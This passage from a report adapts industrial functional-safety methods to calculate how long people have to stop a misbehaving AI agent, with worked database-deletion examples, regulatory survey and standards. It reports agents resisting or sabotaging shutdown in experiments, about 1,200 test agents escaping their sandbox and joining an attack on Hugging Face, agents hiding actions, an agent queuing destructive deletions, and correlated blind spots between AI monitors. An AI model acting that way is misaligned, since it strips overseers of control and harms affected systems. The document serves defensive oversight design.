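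A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants found half of the silent faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The sample is small, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

### What agents do while a decision is pending

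Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. It has since made auto mode, in which the automatic check reviews each action, the default for most individual users and teams. What happens while a decision is pending now depends on the product and its settings:

| Product and setting | What happens |
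|---|---|
| Claude Code with manual approval | The agent waits for the user |
| Claude Code in auto mode | The automatic check decides; if it blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user |
| Auto mode after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Manual approval returns |
| The same, with no user available | The session ends |
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | The agent continues without asking |
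| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | The agent works through its session, and a later comment from a person starts a new one |

BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*, a secondary source, describes the behaviour when no user is available. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes Copilot, which delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before adding it to the main code.

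Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. In those sessions, a person can prevent harm only by noticing a mistake and interrupting the agent.

A pending command does no harm during the wait, because it has not run. But waiting does not stop anything the agent started earlier, such as a script that is still deleting files. Ending the session may not stop such a script either, and it can leave work half-finished, as happened with Grigorev's.

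### Checking before an action or after it

The automatic check in auto mode acts before a command runs. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

With this timing, the check doesn't have to finish before a deadline as a trip does, because the agent cannot cause the harm while it waits for approval. A slow check only delays the agent's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the effect on speed may be small but gives no figure in seconds.

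According to BestHub, when a main agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks each of the second agent's actions and then reviews its whole history once it finishes. If the review finds a problem, the classifier attaches a warning to the result. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad work, but it comes too late to prevent actions that have already taken effect.

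### The missing measurements

No agent maker has published how long a permission request waits for an answer. The closest evidence is *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analysed 35,037 coding sessions from a single day. The median session was active for only 20 percent of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight. But the pauses include waits for new instructions and other agents as well as for approval, so their length doesn't measure how quickly people answer a request.

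Reports of deletions sometimes give the time the deletion took, but not when the owner noticed or how long the owner then needed to stop the agent. Participants in the controlled studies were already at the screen, so none of those studies measured how quickly an on-call engineer answers an alert about an agent at night.

Anthropic could probably fill the first gap from its own records, since it already counts how often users approve and reject requests. The most useful figure would be one that captures slow answers, such as the time within which users answer 95 percent of requests, because an average would hide the long delays that occur when users are away.

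## Setting a human response budget for an AI agent

A human response budget is the longest time a system may wait for a person before an automatic stop must act. A company can calculate one for an AI agent much as a plant calculates how long an operator has after an alarm. No standard appears to prescribe this calculation for agents, so the method below adapts plant practice. The numbers in its main example are invented.

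The budget applies to harm that is already under way, because an action that is still waiting for approval has done no damage.

### The calculation

The budget is what remains of the process safety time after three deductions:

human response budget = process safety time − time to detect − time to stop − margin

A company can find the figures in this order:

1. Name the harmful event, with a number if possible. "The agent damages the database" gives the clock no definite end. "The company loses 6,000 records that it cannot restore" does.
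2. Find the fastest credible path to that event and how long it takes. This is the process safety time. The agent's usual pace is the wrong guide. What counts is the most that its permissions and tools allow, just as an engineer assumes that an inlet valve has failed fully open.
3. Subtract the time to detect, which runs from the first wrong action until an alert reaches a person.
4. Subtract the time to stop, which runs from the command until the harm ceases. It includes instructions the agent has already sent to other systems.
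5. Subtract a margin for errors in the other figures.

The remaining time has to cover everything the person does, from noticing the alert to giving the command. The company should compare that time with the slowest response times it expects, not the average.

If people reliably answer within the budget, the system can alert them first and stop the agent automatically only if the budget runs out. Otherwise, the system should stop the agent as soon as the monitor detects the problem, and a person then decides whether to restart it. If detection and stopping together take longer than the process safety time, even an automatic stop would be too late, so the company has to prevent the action, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls,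 which limit a failure already under way.

A company should measure how long it takes to stop an agent, because it can take longer than it looks. In *AIR* (2026), a study of an incident-response system for agents, deciding whether an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containing the damage and restoring the environment typically took about as long as the agent's own work. If avoiding the harmful event depends on that recovery, the company must budget time for it as well as for halting the agent.

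### An agent that deletes 20 records a second

Suppose an agent with access to a customer database starts deleting the wrong records, and no backup exists. The company decides that losing 6,000 records is the harmful event. The database can delete 20 a second, so the process safety time is 300 seconds. A monitor needs 30 seconds to raise an alert, and cutting off the agent's access takes 10. The company keeps half the process safety time as a margin, following the rule of thumb some engineers use for trips. The second column shows the same agent limited to one deletion a second:

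| | 20 records a second | 1 record a second |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time | 300 s | 6,000 s |
| Time to detect | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time to stop | 10 s | 10 s |
| Margin | 150 s | 3,000 s |
| Human response budget | 110 s | 2,960 s (about 49 minutes) |

At the higher rate, staff who answer in ten minutes are too slow. All 6,000 records would be gone five and a half minutes before they responded, so the automatic stop has to act first.

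It should also act immediately instead of waiting out the 110 seconds. A stop that starts at the alert finishes 40 seconds after the first deletion, when the agent has deleted 800 records, while one that starts 110 seconds later finishes at 150 seconds, after 3,000 deletions. The agent would delete 2,200 more records during a wait in which nobody will answer. Waiting would make sense only if some staff could answer within two minutes and unnecessary stops were expensive, as with the refinery trip that waits five minutes for the control system to recover.

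Once the agent has stopped, the person no longer has to act before more records are deleted. They can read the logs, work out which records are missing and decide whether the agent may continue. People can use their judgement better here than when they have to stop a script in time.

At one record a second, staff have 49 minutes to respond, so those who answer in ten minutes are fast enough. This is also longer than the half-hour that nuclear regulators want before a plant depends on its operators. The automatic stop remains as a backup in case nobody answers.

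The same deductions leave much less time for the two deletions with reported durations. The 103-second deletion of September 2026 would have left a budget of about 11 seconds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so with a 30-second detection time, any stop would have come too late. Only restricting the delete command or keeping backups out of the agent's reach would have helped.

### Giving people more time

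Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the law on halting machines, makes the general point with trains. No rule can shorten the distance that physics requires for braking, but a speed limit can keep that distance adequate. For agents, Perez likewise recommends gates and permissions that act before anyone needs a stop. Rate limits, delayed deletion and staged release, which software teams already use, are ways to apply this idea. Their effect on a response budget is inferred from the arithmetic, not from trials with agents.

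A company can work backwards from its staff to a rate limit. With half the time as margin:

highest safe rate = number of records ÷ (2 × (staff response + time to detect + time to stop))

For staff who answer in ten minutes, this gives a limit of 6,000 ÷ (2 × 640), or about 4.7 records a second. If the slowest answers take 30 minutes, the limit falls to about 1.6 records a second.

Limiting deletions to one a second instead of 20 would increase the time needed to remove 60,000 expired records from 50 minutes to almost 17 hours. A company might keep the lower limit for agents and let a person lift it for a particular job.

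The limit has to apply to all agents together. Ten agents that may each delete one record a second can together delete ten a second, which reduces the budget from 49 minutes to 4 minutes 20 seconds. The database should enforce the limit, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also ignore an instruction to work slowly.

A lower deletion rate can also delay detection. The 49-minute budget holds only if the monitor still raises an alert after 30 seconds. A monitor that alerts after 600 deletions would take 30 seconds at the higher rate but ten minutes at the lower one, which would reduce the budget to about 40 minutes.

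Delayed deletion adds more time than any practical rate limit. If the database hides deleted records for 24 hours before erasing them, the first permanent loss comes a day after the first deletion. The budget is then about 12 hours, even if a single command hides every record at once. The company may still have an outage until somebody restores the records. The protection disappears if the agent can shorten the delay or empty the store of hidden records.

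Staged release suits irreversible actions, such as sending emails. An agent writing to 6,000 customers could send the first 60 messages and then pause for an hour before sending the rest. After the same deductions, a person would have about 29 minutes to stop the remaining 5,940. The company must be able to tolerate 60 wrong emails, so staged release does not suit cases where one message could do serious harm.

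When a slower process is impractical, the alternative is a safeguard that doesn't depend on how fast people act. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules for protecting a stalled train in London. The guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile and laid small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. As trains became faster, the walk became too long. Crews later used radio, telephones and a clip that connects the two rails and turns the signals to danger without anyone having to decide.

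### Proposals to apply functional safety to AI

The most direct link between plant safety and AI is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints it. It covers AI inside a safety function and also ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

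- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover part of it, and engineers can fill the gap with additional methods.
- Class III: no known methods reduce the risk enough.

Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, which makes it hard to justify using one as the stop itself. But if engineers isolate the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function, for example with a sandbox, the existing standards apply whatever the AI's class. An agent with a simple, separate stop could come close to this arrangement, but would not fully match it. An agent that makes frequent mistakes also places frequent demands on the stop, and the report puts AI that changes the demand rate in a stricter category.

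The report suggests adding a supervisor, which can be a second safety system or a person. It warns that a person may not reduce the risk enough and may even add to it. Its example is a driver who doesn't know the road is icy and takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is to turn this advice into requirements. Part 1 is for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, its British counterpart, says the series also considers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

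Other authors have discussed applying safety integrity levels to AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains how the levels work and complains that AI researchers had made little effort to adapt such methods, but also sees major limitations in transferring them directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that similar levels could improve safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify releasing an advanced model, and that the capability levels AI companies already use may be an equivalent. The resemblance is loose, because a capability level describes how dangerous a model could be, while a safety integrity level describes how dependably a safeguard works.

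In principle, testers can measure how reliable an agent's safeguard is. Claude Code's automatic check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, slightly more than the 10 percent limit for SIL 1. But a different set of commands could have produced a result well away from that limit. A rate limit in a database is much easier to test, because the tester only has to check whether it blocks the excess deletions.

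No published layer of protection analysis of an AI agent seems to exist, although *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) multiplies the failure probabilities of layers in the same way. It proposes several safeguards against unlawful acts by agents, including fixed rules, an evaluator that interprets meaning, and escalation to a responsible person. It acknowledges that correlated failures, such as those described in research on collusion between AI systems, reduce the protection.

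Shared blind spots are a serious problem when one AI model checks another. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten, and half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about one in 19, instead of the one in 100 expected if their misses were independent. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), which is not about AI, notes that independence often can't be achieved in complex, interdependent systems.

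Multiplying probabilities also leaves out time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on particle accelerators, warns that even a fully independent barrier may act too late.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) do include time in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, and their model is the closest published one to a response budget. In the model, a system can move from safe to compromised, then to detected, contained and recovered, or it can reach catastrophe first. They calculate the chance of catastrophe within a chosen period, with and without safeguards.

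One example from Karim and colleagues is a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits something. Within 0.75 seconds, the safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 77 to 51 percent, a factor of only 1.5. Karim and colleagues use default values as inputs and say the resulting risk scores are only for comparison. The analyst also chooses the period, whereas the process itself determines a process safety time.

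Robots already have response-time budgets like those used in plants. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds up the delays between a person crossing a light beam and the robot coming to rest. The worst case is about 1.1 seconds, most of it for the mechanical stop. Nobody could expect a human supervisor to act within that time.

*A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, uses three criteria to decide where an agent belongs, which are human reaction time, how irreversible an error would be, and how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system. It keeps agents out of protection that must act within milliseconds or seconds, and gives them decisions that take minutes to days, where people already take part.

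Past incidents give some support for automatic limits. According to *The CASE Framework* (2026), a restriction on permissions or an automatic cut-off would have contained most of the oversight breakdowns it examined. But it classifies each incident by the first layer that could have interrupted it, assuming that layer worked correctly. This shows where a stop was possible, but not whether a real one would have been fast enough.

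### What regulators require

Laws contain little about stopping agents and less about how quickly it must happen. Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements for a stop in only seven. Only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state" but does not define that state.

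The deadlines Perez reports are too long for a running agent. California gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled required labels on AI-generated content. An EU authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system.

Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, which has no legal force, comes closer to a plant's specification. It requires developers to describe how they would turn a feature off and how long the shutdown would take to reach every endpoint. That duration is the time to stop in the budget calculation.

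Financial regulators have shown interest in both approvals and stops. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports advice that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes work on stopping automatic trading. Firms that set approval triggers must also decide how long they can wait for a person to answer.

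Governments disagree about a general power to shut AI down. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require large developers to be able to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

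Rules on restarting are even scarcer. Perez found no AI law that says who may return a stopped system to service, or on what evidence. Aviation has such rules. After the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, each aircraft could fly again only once it had received specified corrections.

### Can anyone know an agent's fastest path?

Physics determines how fast a vessel's pressure rises, and an engineer can put an upper limit on that rate. An agent, however, chooses its own actions and may take a different route to the same harm each time.

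The best reply to this objection is to measure the agent's permissions instead of its behaviour. If the database accepts at most one deletion a second, 6,000 deletions take at least 6,000 seconds, however the agent reasons. This largely answers the objection for an agent with a few narrow tools.

Nobody can list every path open to an agent that can write and run its own programs with internet access, so a response budget can't depend on a complete list. Even a boundary meant to close off those paths can fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test with reduced safeguards found a way out of their test environment. According to Perez, some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A budget that treated the test environment as a firm limit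 would have been wrong from the start. The calculation has to treat the boundary as a safeguard that can fail.

It can also be unclear when the response time starts. Perez describes agents that drift into harm through a series of small, reasonable-looking steps, none of which justifies a stop on its own. In a study Perez cites, a monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step took five seconds, the warning would be about 18 seconds, which could be enough for an automatic stop but hardly enough for a person to respond.

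### Harm that nobody can count

The calculation needs a number for its end point, but leaked secrets, bad medical advice and lost trust are not as easy to count as deleted records. The definition of harm in ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment, so some of these harms may lie outside functional safety.

Engineers measure process safety time up to the point where a vessel reaches its design limit. A company can similarly measure up to a threshold it can detect before the harm occurs, such as a set number of files an agent has copied to an outside address. The threshold has to come early enough, and people may disagree about where to set it.

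For some harms, no substitute helps. If the first leaked password is enough to let an intruder in, the process safety time is practically zero and there is no budget to calculate. The method is still useful because it shows that the company must prevent the action, but it can't be used to work out how much prevention is enough, so the objection stands in these cases.

### Agents that avoid being stopped

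Unlike a chemical reaction, an AI agent might try to prevent its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, whose standing instructions are supposed to take priority over the user's.

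Those experiments were designed to provoke resistance. In more realistic scenarios that Perez also cites, the rate was about 16 percent. Among 1,213 real incidents of AI harm, Perez found only two cases of resistance: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that resisted attempts to correct it. The low count is only weakly reassuring, because just 120 of the incidents involved systems acting with much autonomy, and successful resistance may never appear in a public database.

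The stop should be placed where the agent cannot reach it. A model only produces output, which other software has to carry out, so a person can withdraw the agent's credentials or cut its connection without the model's cooperation. Plants keep the trip separate from the control system for a similar reason.

The reply works for an agent with one set of credentials in one place, but it is weaker for an agent that has started programs elsewhere or can obtain new credentials. Such an agent may try another tool if one is cut off, and instructions it has already issued keep running after the model is halted. The time to stop then depends on how long it takes to shut down the last system involved, and several companies may control these systems. An agent that hides its actions could also make the time to detect almost unlimited. Failure rates for random faults do not apply to such an agent, just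 as they did not apply to the Triton attack. This is the strongest objection for capable agents with broad access, and a larger margin does not resolve it.

Agents can also stop too easily. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who sent it, and the response budget should include the time for that check.

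### Stopping halfway

An interrupted agent may leave a payment sent but not recorded, or a system half moved to a new server. Plants and railways have the same problem. In July 2013 an engineer left a train of crude oil parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

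Whoever deploys an agent should define its safe state beforehand and account for the time needed to reach it when setting the response budget. If the agent in the records example had to finish or reverse its current work before losing access, and this took 60 seconds instead of 10, the budget would fall from 110 seconds to 60. Databases can help by grouping related changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Perez reports that many deployed agents still lack this protection.

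With such preparation, the objection is a reason to design the stop carefully rather than omit it. The objection remains serious for an agent whose continuing work keeps something safe, such as one that balances the supply of electricity. Halting that agent is safe only if a person or a simpler controller fully takes over within the process safety time.
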